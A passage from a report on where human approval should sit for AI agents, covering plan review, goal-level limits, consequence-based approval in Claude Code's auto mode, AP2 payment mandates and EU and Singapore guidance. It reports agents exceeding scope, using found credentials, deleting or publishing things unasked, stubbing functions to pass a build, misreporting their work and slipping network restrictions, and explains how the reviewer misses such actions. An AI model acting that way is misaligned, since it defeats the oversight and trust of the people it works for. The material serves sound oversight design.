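People also review a plan early. Zhu and Cai warn that an approval prompt may arrive after the decision that mattered. By the time an agent asks to delete thirty branches, it has already chosen a rule for selecting them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype whose users approve a plan before the agent acts. They point out that agents can work for a few minutes or several hours, so a misunderstanding is much easier to correct at the start. Someone who discovers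 it late also has a reason to let it pass, because refusing means discarding the work.

Plan review is also meant to reduce approval fatigue by replacing many small decisions with one about the overall strategy. According to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* (2026), the overall strategy is usually where users most want to exercise judgment.

Users often know things that help them judge a strategy but would be hard to apply to single actions. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. Although the request is clear and the plan is reasonable, a user who knows that the only official seller is Microsoft's website can change that line of the plan without reading any code.

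### Plan modes in coding agents

Coding agents with a plan mode follow much the same sequence. The agent explores without changing anything and proposes a plan. The user can edit the plan or send it back, and the agent starts work once the user approves it.

The harness usually enforces the read-only phase. Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, a guide to a coding assistant, describes a filter that removes the model's tools for editing files and running commands. Tools that connect the agent to outside services through the Model Context Protocol remain available, so the agent can still make changes through any of them that allow it. Claude Code still allows shell commands during planning, but the automated reviewer or the user normally has to approve any it doesn't recognise as read-only. It also blocks edits, unless the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions. In that case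 it only instructs the model not to edit, and any edit the model attempts goes ahead.

When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and let the automated reviewer check the work, approve it and review each edit personally, ask for changes, or rewrite the plan in a text editor. Anthropic says that approval ends plan mode and switches to another permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. In its account of plan mode, Anthropic doesn't describe any step that compares the agent's actions with the plan. With the automated reviewer, the agent can edit most files in the project without any review, including files that aren't in the plan. A user who reviews each edit would see such a change, but would have to remember that it wasn't in the plan.

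Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar division in a coding agent for data work. In plan mode, the agent can search code, read documentation and ask questions, but it can't modify files. In agent mode, it can use all its tools, including shell commands and statements that change a database. Because access depends on the mode, approving a plan to change one file doesn't limit the agent to that file.

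A user may also want to review plans without reviewing actions. According to xAI's *plan mode*, the guide to another coding agent, the plan review still appears when the user has set the agent to approve every action automatically. xAI recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for renames or obvious bug fixes. The agent can also enter plan mode on its own when it finds a task ambiguous, which helps users who haven't noticed the ambiguity themselves.

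### Writing the plan together

In co-planning, the person and the agent write the plan together. In Magentic-UI, a lead model called the Orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. If a request seems unclear, it asks the user a question. It then writes a plan with the structure

Plan = [PlanStep₁, PlanStep₂, …, PlanStepₙ], where PlanStep = (agent name, title, details).

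For example, if a user wants a table of recent papers on a subject, the plan's first step is for the browsing agent to search for the papers and collect their details, and the second is for the coding agent to create the file. The user can rewrite a step, send a message asking for a change or request a new plan. The Orchestrator then produces a revised version, and this continues until the user accepts one.

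Mozannar and colleagues considered letting the Orchestrator write the plan as a computer program, which could express more complicated procedures. They chose a list of steps in ordinary language because users would find a program harder to understand. The user and the agent work from the same list, so editing it directly changes the agent's instructions.

This gives users more freedom than they had with TaskBoard, but TaskBoard had a dedicated planner that checked each change against fixed constraints. In Magentic-UI, a language model has to work out how an edit affects the other steps, and the model may miss a conflict.

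Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that co-planning exposes ambiguity, lets people contribute what they know, uses their planning skills where these are better than the agent's, and allows them to watch the work less closely afterwards. Their scores on standard benchmarks come from runs without a user, so those scores don't show whether co-planning helps.

Schreckenghost and colleagues suggested another benefit when they proposed that space crews build plans together with 3T's planner. Crew members who helped build plans would understand the planning process and be better prepared to adjust a plan when something unexpected happened. This is a reason to involve people in writing the plan instead of only showing them a finished one. The benefit probably matters more on a mission lasting months than for someone buying a charger.

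### What approval of a plan covers

A person who says yes to a plan may be approving the general approach, the list of steps, or every action those steps turn out to need.

Suppose the agent cleaning up old branches explores the repository and proposes a plan. It will treat a branch as old once someone has merged its work into the main version, list all such branches, and delete them. The user had worried that the agent would judge branches by age and destroy unfinished work. Merging seems a much better test, so the user approves.

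If the user approved only the approach, the agent knows which test to apply but still needs permission to delete anything. If the user approved the steps, they have also agreed to a deletion, though the plan doesn't specify whether it will happen on their own machine, the shared server or both. If they approved every action the steps require, the agent may delete colleagues' branches from the server.

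The agent might go further if the server refused the deletion. Anthropic reports that overeager agents have used credentials they happened to find and deleted things that seemed to be in the way. An approved plan can make the limits of the user's permission harder to see, because the agent can treat each new action as part of a deletion the user has already approved. The agent would then be treating the user's opinion about which branches are old as permission to change a server that other people depend on.

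The interface can separate these meanings. Claude Code does so in part by letting users choose whether to review each edit as well as the plan. Magentic-UI requires approval for certain actions even after the user has accepted the plan. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicks are possibly irreversible, so a separate model determines whether each one needs approval.

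Anthropic's automated reviewer also has a fallback rule for deletions, which blocks the removal of any lasting resource that the agent didn't create during the session, unless the user has named that resource. This works well when the user types the name, but it is less clear what should happen when the agent writes thirty branch names into a plan and the user approves it. The approval is stronger authorisation for those deletions if the user checked the names than if they looked only at the test for old branches.

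Separate approvals bring back some of the prompts that plan approval was meant to avoid. A plan could reduce these prompts by listing the consequential actions and exactly what each would affect. The user could then approve twelve named deletions on the server together, and the agent would have to ask before making a thirteenth.

### When the plan goes out of date

The main objection to plan approval is that agents keep learning after they have written the plan. Even an agent that explores before planning may not discover that an edit breaks a test until it makes the edit, or that a product is out of stock until it tries to buy it. If it then follows the original plan, it ignores what it has learned, but if it changes course, it may do something that nobody approved.

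People can reduce this problem by leaving details until later. Schreckenghost and colleagues described two levels of planning for long space missions. A mission plan covered up to two years and gave tasks rough time windows, while a more detailed activity plan covered a week to a few months. For critical work, such as leaving the vehicle, the crew would also prepare contingency plans for likely failures. A language-model agent could plan in stages too, first proposing how to find old branches and, after finding them, proposing which to delete. The user would make two decisions instead of one, but would have better information for the second.

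Some surprises would remain, and the usual reply is that a material change should require a fresh approval. Schreckenghost and colleagues offer a way to decide what is material. They considered a plan valid as long as the goals and constraints behind it still held. If replanning changed either, a person should check that the change didn't endanger the crew or the mission. They also wanted people to know when the software had replanned, why, and what had changed.

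Under this test, the agent could delete the branches in another order without new approval. It should ask again if it discovered that a live product still depended on one of the merged branches, because the user had assumed that merged branches were no longer in use. 3T's planner stored its goals and constraints in a form that software could check, but an agent's written plan may leave such an assumption unstated. If the plan stated it, both the agent and the user could check it.

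The same problem affects permissions that last beyond one task. Zhu and Cai observe that while an agent works on a schedule, policies may change, assumptions may stop holding, and its work may begin to affect new people. They recommend setting explicit conditions for renewing its permission. Saved plans need similar care. Magentic-UI can turn a finished task into a plan for later use, but changed circumstances may have made the plan unsuitable by then.

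Someone or something has to notice a material change before a new approval can happen. In 3T, the planner monitored the sequencer's memory for signs that the plan had failed. In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator assesses progress in each round and decides whether the plan it wrote needs revision. If so, the system returns to planning and asks the user to approve the new version. Otherwise the work continues under the old approval.

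Claude Code's users can return to plan mode at any time, but they first have to realise that the plan needs another look, and the agent may not prompt them. According to Anthropic, auto mode, in which the automated reviewer checks actions, encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. A user who approves a plan and selects auto mode is therefore less likely to hear about a change that the agent considers minor.

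Mozannar and colleagues also told their agents to interrupt the user as little as possible. They chose the wording through informal testing because they had no reliable measure of when to interrupt. If the agent asks about every revision, the user loses the benefit of deciding once at the start, but if it asks too rarely, the approval may no longer apply to the work.

Users can look for changes themselves. Magentic-UI shows the agent's actions as they happen and lets the user pause at any time. But Mozannar and colleagues hoped that approving a plan would let people watch less closely, and people who do so are less likely to notice when the plan goes out of date. Schreckenghost and colleagues recognised that people might not have time to help during a critical or time-limited activity. The software might sometimes have to update the plan afterwards.

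The harness can detect some changes without relying on the model or the user. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites the browsing agent may visit, and the agent must ask before visiting any other. If the user had listed only Microsoft's website, the harness would stop the agent from looking for the charger elsewhere without permission. But it would not detect that the agent had chosen the wrong charger on Microsoft's site.

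## The case for approving goals and limits

The case for goal-level approval is that people should make most of their decisions before the work starts. They should say what the agent should achieve, what it may use and what counts as done, and leave the rest to the agent. Decisions in this form, such as a list of permitted websites, stay in force however often the agent changes its plan.

The main argument for approving goals and limits is how long agents can work. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour Codex run and Claude Code work that lasted several days. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four sessions open at once. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes.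 If it had stopped for approval at midnight, it would probably have waited until morning. He could hardly have written a plan at 10 p.m. that accounted for what a night of experiments would find.

People already delegate to colleagues this way. A manager gives an experienced engineer a job and a budget without approving each command the engineer types. The teaming level of 3T used the same idea. But an experienced colleague knows many limits that nobody has written down, and has earned the manager's trust through past work. An agent new to a project has only its training and the text in its context, so a person who approves its goal has to spell out more.

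### What the approval has to contain

"Clean up old branches" was a goal, and approving it settled almost nothing. A meaningful approval needs five parts, which in that case might have looked like this:

| Part | In the branch case | What upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Remove finished branches from my machine | The model's reading of the words |
| Resources and accounts | This repository, with no right to change the server | The harness, which withholds tools and credentials |
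| Forbidden effects | Nobody loses unfinished work | The harness for actions it can recognise, otherwise the model |
| Budget | At most 30 turns | The harness, which counts them |
| Test of completion | No merged branch remains, and every unmerged one does | The harness if a program can run the test, otherwise the model or a person |

The harness can enforce the budget and the choice of accounts without understanding the task. An agent that has no credentials for the server can't delete branches there, however it interprets "old". Forbidden effects are harder to enforce. Software can recognise a deletion that breaks the rule "never delete anything on the server", but if the rule is "don't lose anyone's work", the model has to judge which actions would break it.

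No software can enforce the whole objective. The agent could respect the budget and the choice of accounts and still delete the wrong branches on the user's own machine. The test of completion comes closest to enforcing the objective, because it lets a program check part of it. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve scores on an evaluation of its driving software, so the score shows whether each change helped. But a score can nearly always go higher, so the budget has to end the run.

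### Porting Bun with one supervising engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that result. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Over 11 days in May 2026, he ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code. Typically, one instance of Claude did a task, two others searched the result for bugs, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances together wrote 1,300 lines a minute, far more than one person could read.

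Sumner concentrated on the goal and the process. He wanted the new version to behave like the old one and keep its structure, and he postponed other improvements until after the port. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, which produced a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The port would be ready to merge when Bun's existing test suite passed on all six platforms. The suite makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so it could test both versions.

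The written instructions needed several corrections. About two minutes into the full run, instances of the model were using git commands that disturbed one another's work, and Sumner had Claude add a rule against them. Later he asked for all the components to compile, and the model satisfied the wording of the request by replacing functions that contained errors with stubs, placeholders that do none of the work. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. When some of the tests threatened to overload the machine, he decided that instructions weren't enough and had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

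Once the suite passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code into Bun's main version. He held back the release until he was more confident. He has since counted 19 regressions, all fixed. In one, a step that worked in debug builds was missing from the builds users receive. In another, a leftover placeholder value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some projects exceeded the lower limit. More than a million checks had missed these faults, and an agent whose goal is to pass a test suite has little reason to look for faults the suite doesn't catch.

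The port shows that one person can direct far more work than they could approve step by step, but the conditions were favourable. Few projects have such a thorough test suite, and version control kept the old code intact until the merge. Sumner also knew the program well and monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions. Model use cost about $165,000 at list prices, which is a good reason to include a budget in the approval. By Sumner's own estimate, three engineers would have needed about a year. Willison (2026) provides independent evidence that the port is in use, having found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

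### Signing for an intention or a basket

Software can enforce more when an agent is shopping, because a program can easily compare a price with a limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a proposed standard for purchases by agents. In an earlier version, described in IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, a user could sign an "intent mandate" for an agent to buy concert tickets as soon as they went on sale, with a price limit and other conditions. A separate "cart mandate" recorded the exact item and price. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, keeps the distinction under new names. An open mandate contains the user's constraints, and a closed mandate authorises one checkout.

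Under AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees and signs the final checkout, much like someone approving a tool call. A user who will be absent signs open mandates instead. The shopping agent drafts them from the user's request, and a separate screen, which must run without a language model, displays them for signature. The mandates include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.

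When the tickets go on sale, the merchant sends the agent a signed checkout. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The merchant compares the checkout with every constraint the user signed, and the company that supplies the payment details does the same for the payment. If either finds a mismatch, it returns an error and the purchase stops. Both must run these checks in deterministic code, even if they use language models for other work. So a model that misread the price limit couldn't overspend, as long as the other parties followed the specification.

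AP2 can enforce a constraint only if its type has a fixed format and a procedure for evaluating it. A maximum price is easy to express this way, but "good seats" would first have to be turned into a list of acceptable sections. The agent also drafts the constraints, so it can write a misunderstanding into the mandate before the user signs. The user can catch the mistake only by comparing the constraints on the screen with what they meant.

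AP2 may still change. Google has given the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop it.

### The person's role during the work

A person who approves a goal may still have a lot to do afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the role the user takes.

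| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work, while the agent helps on request and acts on its own suggestions only after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares the tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs credentials or reaches a consequential action |
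| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs and can only shut the agent down |

Goal-level approval fits level 4 best. The user can specify before the run which actions will need approval, and the agent displays its plan without asking for comments. At level 5, the user can't change the agent's course once it has the goal. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though the agents might be justifiable in a closed environment where they can't affect the outside world. Sumner gave his agents a goal but changed their instructions during the run, so he acted more like a consultant.

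Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as something developers can choose separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Goal-level approval is meant to produce a similar combination, in which the agent asks few questions but can take only limited actions.

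The level alone doesn't specify those means. A user could be the "approver" for an agent confined to one folder or for one with access to a company's bank account. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run with particular tools in a particular environment. Changing either could invalidate the certificate. Approval of a goal should also lapse when the tools or environment change, because a person who agreed to let an agent tidy a database with read access hasn't agreed to let it do so with permission to delete.

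### When the model exceeds its limits

The main objection is that an agent may not stay within the limits. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling the user about its work.

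Both faults are especially serious for someone who has approved only a goal. That person may first learn of an unauthorised action from the agent's report, and then only if the report is accurate.

The first fault may also be hard to separate from the persistence that long jobs require. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at completing tasks instead of stopping short. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope and still let it push through obstacles. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives a failure rate, so it is unclear how often users would have encountered the failures. OpenAI found the problem before release, but testing can't guarantee that a model will respect every limit in every job.

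The reply is that the important limits shouldn't depend on the model's compliance. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that developers write a "behavioral envelope", a specification of what an application may do, including its permissions and the points that require human oversight. While the agents work, separate software checks their interactions with tools, data and one another against this specification. It also controls changes to the application, such as adding another agent. The software carries out only what the specification permits, whatever the model proposes. Their prototype of selected parts shows that the mechanism can run, but not how well it would contain a capable agent in daily use.

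AP2 applies the same principle to payments. A model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might try to buy tickets above the user's price limit, but the merchant's check would reject the purchase. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands in Claude Code's settings, so the automated reviewer can't allow them. These rules match only the wording of a command, so the firmest limits belong in the sandbox and in the permissions of the accounts the agent uses.

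Software limits can have gaps too. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A more persistent model is likely to try more ways of finishing its task, which gives it more chances to run into a gap. People who approve only the goal still need monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, and a way to stop the work quickly.

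Other limits depend too much on circumstances to write down in advance. Vorwerck's customers let agents work alone on most tasks but make exceptions. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. The Nuro engineer looks over each code review Claude writes for him before it goes to a colleague, and a manager at Garner Health has told the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

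## The case for placing approval by consequence instead of by level

The exceptions these engineers make come from different levels. A change to production infrastructure is usually a tool call, a code review is a finished piece of work, and a message to a colleague may be one step of a plan or the whole goal. In each case a mistake would do serious damage, or would affect somebody else before the engineer could correct it. Placing approval by consequence turns this habit into a rule. The agent should ask people to approve acts that could do serious harm, at any level, and do everything else without asking.

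### Three reasons to stop

Under such a rule, an agent stops for approval when an act can't be undone, reaches people outside the work, or goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic describes three actions blocked by auto mode inside the company that illustrate these reasons. In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster of computers runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the third case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

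Approval at a fixed level would have handled these badly. Uploading a report and setting up access to billing are ordinary goals, so a person who approved only goals would have had no reason to refuse them. A plan would probably not have included the public site, because the agent turned to it only after the upload failed. A person approving every tool call would have seen the command that needed review, but among many harmless ones. Sometimes the goal is the right level for approval. If a user tells an agent to delete last year's backups, the irreversible act is in the request itself, so the best time to confirm it is before the agent starts.

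Most of the potential harm comes from a few of an agent's steps. The rest of its work is mostly reading files, running tests and editing text that version control can restore. A person who inspects those routine steps prevents little harm and has less attention left for the risky ones. If the harness asks for approval only before risky steps, prompts are rare enough to be worth reading, and an agent left running overnight stops only if it reaches one. Like a limit set with the goal, this rule still applies when the agent abandons its plan.

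People can still review actions afterwards if they went ahead without approval. Zhou and colleagues count low confidence as a reason to halt, along with irreversible actions and sensitive data. That would bring in a person when the agent is unsure, even if the action looks harmless.

Software can look up some of the facts that a tool call leaves out, such as whether a copy of a file exists or whether a repository is public. It can't look up whether an act goes beyond the request, because that depends on what the user meant.

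### How auto mode sorts tool calls

Claude Code's auto mode is the most fully documented attempt to sort actions this way. Anthropic says that tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project and calls that the user's own narrow permission rules allow. The automated reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the creation of subagents, which take on part of the work.

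The exemption for project edits works if somebody reviews the changes before they take effect outside the project. An edit that goes straight into a live product is still easy to reverse, but it may affect customers before anyone reverses it.

The reviewer is a language model with long written instructions to judge an action by what it would do instead of how the command looks, so when the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer judges the script. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares, and finally considers whether the user asked for the action. Organisations can change the rules and exceptions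 and add services they trust. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository in which the agent is working.

Under the instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block the deletion because the user might have meant another job, and the job the agent chose might have belonged to a colleague.

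The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It removes the results because files and web pages may contain instructions that an attacker has planted for the agent (prompt injection). A separate check scans the results and warns the agent if they look suspicious. Removing the explanations and results also hides useful evidence. If the agent acts on a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including them, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions.

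To save time and money, the reviewer works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action.

Subagents need extra checks because they take their instructions from the main agent. Those instructions would look like the user's to a reviewer that read only the subagent's session. The reviewer therefore examines the task when the main agent hands it over, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks everything the subagent did and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

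When the reviewer refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts a person. If the agent is running where no one can answer, the harness ends the run. By August 2026 Anthropic had also added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

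Auto mode therefore does not follow the rule that people should see every consequential act. If the reviewer classifies a deletion as something the user asked for, the deletion goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent usually tries something else, though it may ask the user for permission. As a result, a person may see very few of the consequential acts. A stricter version would send every irreversible act to a person, even those the user seems to have requested, which would produce more prompts.

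### What the reviewer blocked and missed

In March 2026 Anthropic published the reviewer's results on three sets of actions. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Quick first stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
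| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

Forty mistaken blocks in 10,000 calls are few enough for long jobs, because an agent would meet one every 250 calls on average and would normally need a single retry each time. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto between mid-May and early August included at least one refusal, but that figure doesn't separate mistaken refusals from correct ones.

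The nine misses are more worrying. The 52 overeager actions came from real sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The set is also small, so even if it were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The table also shows that the second stage removed about 810 mistaken blocks but let through five or six more of the overeager actions.

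In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code). The agent then tries to force-push, which can overwrite the history of the work on the server, and the reviewer treats the cleanup request as permission to do so. The reviewer can also treat a user's approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

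Consent is harder to judge than danger because it depends on what the user meant. A force-push does much the same thing whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise the danger from the command. To judge consent, the reviewer has to work out how much the user meant a request such as "clean up" to cover, and the user often hasn't decided. The reviewer can easily mistake a request on the same subject as the action for permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

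When an act is clearly dangerous and the permission for it is doubtful, there is good reason to ask the user, who could often settle the doubt in a moment. But this would help only if the reviewer detected the doubt, and in these cases it had apparently treated the permission as given. Asking about every dangerous act would have caught the misses in which the reviewer identified the danger, but it would also have interrupted users who had given clear instructions.

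Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully.

### Comparing flagged sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured harm, with 0 for a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

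Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, and some people may keep manual approval because they work on riskier systems. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if its users were no safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group or whether people checked the model's grades, and it was evaluating its own product. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode blocked. That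 result also supports auto mode, but it isn't independent either.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions every few steps. But he points out that it would not have prevented 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, because an attacker can keep looking for whatever the reviewer misses.

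Anthropic's evidence on such attacks comes from two outside firms. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each, and reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. The automated reviewer can't explain most of this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks turned off. The other firm, Apollo Research, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

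Willison would like more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in outside software that the agent seems to have a good reason to install. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Limits on access work without anyone having to recognise a dangerous act when it comes. But many useful jobs, such as repairing a production database, need some dangerous access. Anthropic also finds sandboxes laborious to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability. The two approaches work well together, because restricting access reduces the number of harmful acts an agent could commit, and approval by consequence can cover those that remain possible.

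More people will soon rely on this kind of sorting. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that, from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published safety data covered only Claude Code, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. Work in other apps may not be under version control.

### Where official guidance puts approval points

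European law ties human oversight to risk but does not specify where an agent should stop for approval. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's rule on oversight, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output.

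The article sets only one fixed approval point and does not require a person to approve each plan or action. That point applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance. No one using the system may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This places approval by consequence, since the system may search for matches without approval and people have to agree only before a match affects someone.

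These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III lists systems by what people use them for, so a coding agent doesn't become high-risk merely by working alone.

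Singapore's guidance is more specific about when an agent should need approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to define these points. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

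The framework makes no exception for irreversible acts the user appears to have requested, so it comes closer than auto mode to showing people every consequential act. Unusual behaviour is also a useful criterion. An overlong delivery route may do little harm in itself, but it suggests that something has gone wrong with the agent's reasoning or data.

Final decisions belong on the list because the consequences don't always come from a tool call. One of IMDA's examples is X0PA, a recruitment software company whose system leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. An agent that ranks applicants may only read files and record scores, yet its ranking can keep someone from getting a job. A rule that required approval for destructive commands would not cover that ranking.

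Organisations also disagree about which actions need approval. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files freely but by default needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Anthropic's auto mode allows edits inside the project without approval. Tencent allows looser settings for projects such as an internal documentation site and recommends stricter ones for projects with access to secrets or production systems, where the same edit could do more damage. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language when it proposes them.

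For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed software controls to instructions in a prompt, much as Willison does. If an action needs approval and no reviewer is available, the software should refuse it by default. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, since a low rate may mean they are approving requests without checking them. That rate should be easier to interpret once reviewers no longer receive routine requests.

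Sorting actions by consequence would still not stop an agent from spending a whole night building the wrong thing out of edits that are each harmless and easy to undo. For complex cases, IMDA suggests that a person edit the agent's plan before work begins, which may be more productive than approving or rejecting it.

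## Does an approved plan bind an agent that plans and acts with one model?

Editing a plan before work begins, as IMDA suggests, is worthwhile only if the agent then follows the edited version. People who worked with 3T had good reason to expect this, because a plan step could start only a stored procedure, which could start only skills that programmers had already built. Approving "unload the camera" therefore limited the robot to what the unloading procedures could do.

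In most language-model agents, the same model writes the plan and later chooses each tool call. The approved plan is only part of the text in the model's context, and the basic loop doesn't compare the next call with it. Unless something else ties the calls to the plan, approving the plan doesn't limit what the agent can do, and the comparison with layered robots makes plan review look safer than it is.

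This argument is largely right about the plan. But it exaggerates how tightly plans bound the robots, and it leaves out the harness.

### How far a plan bound a layered robot

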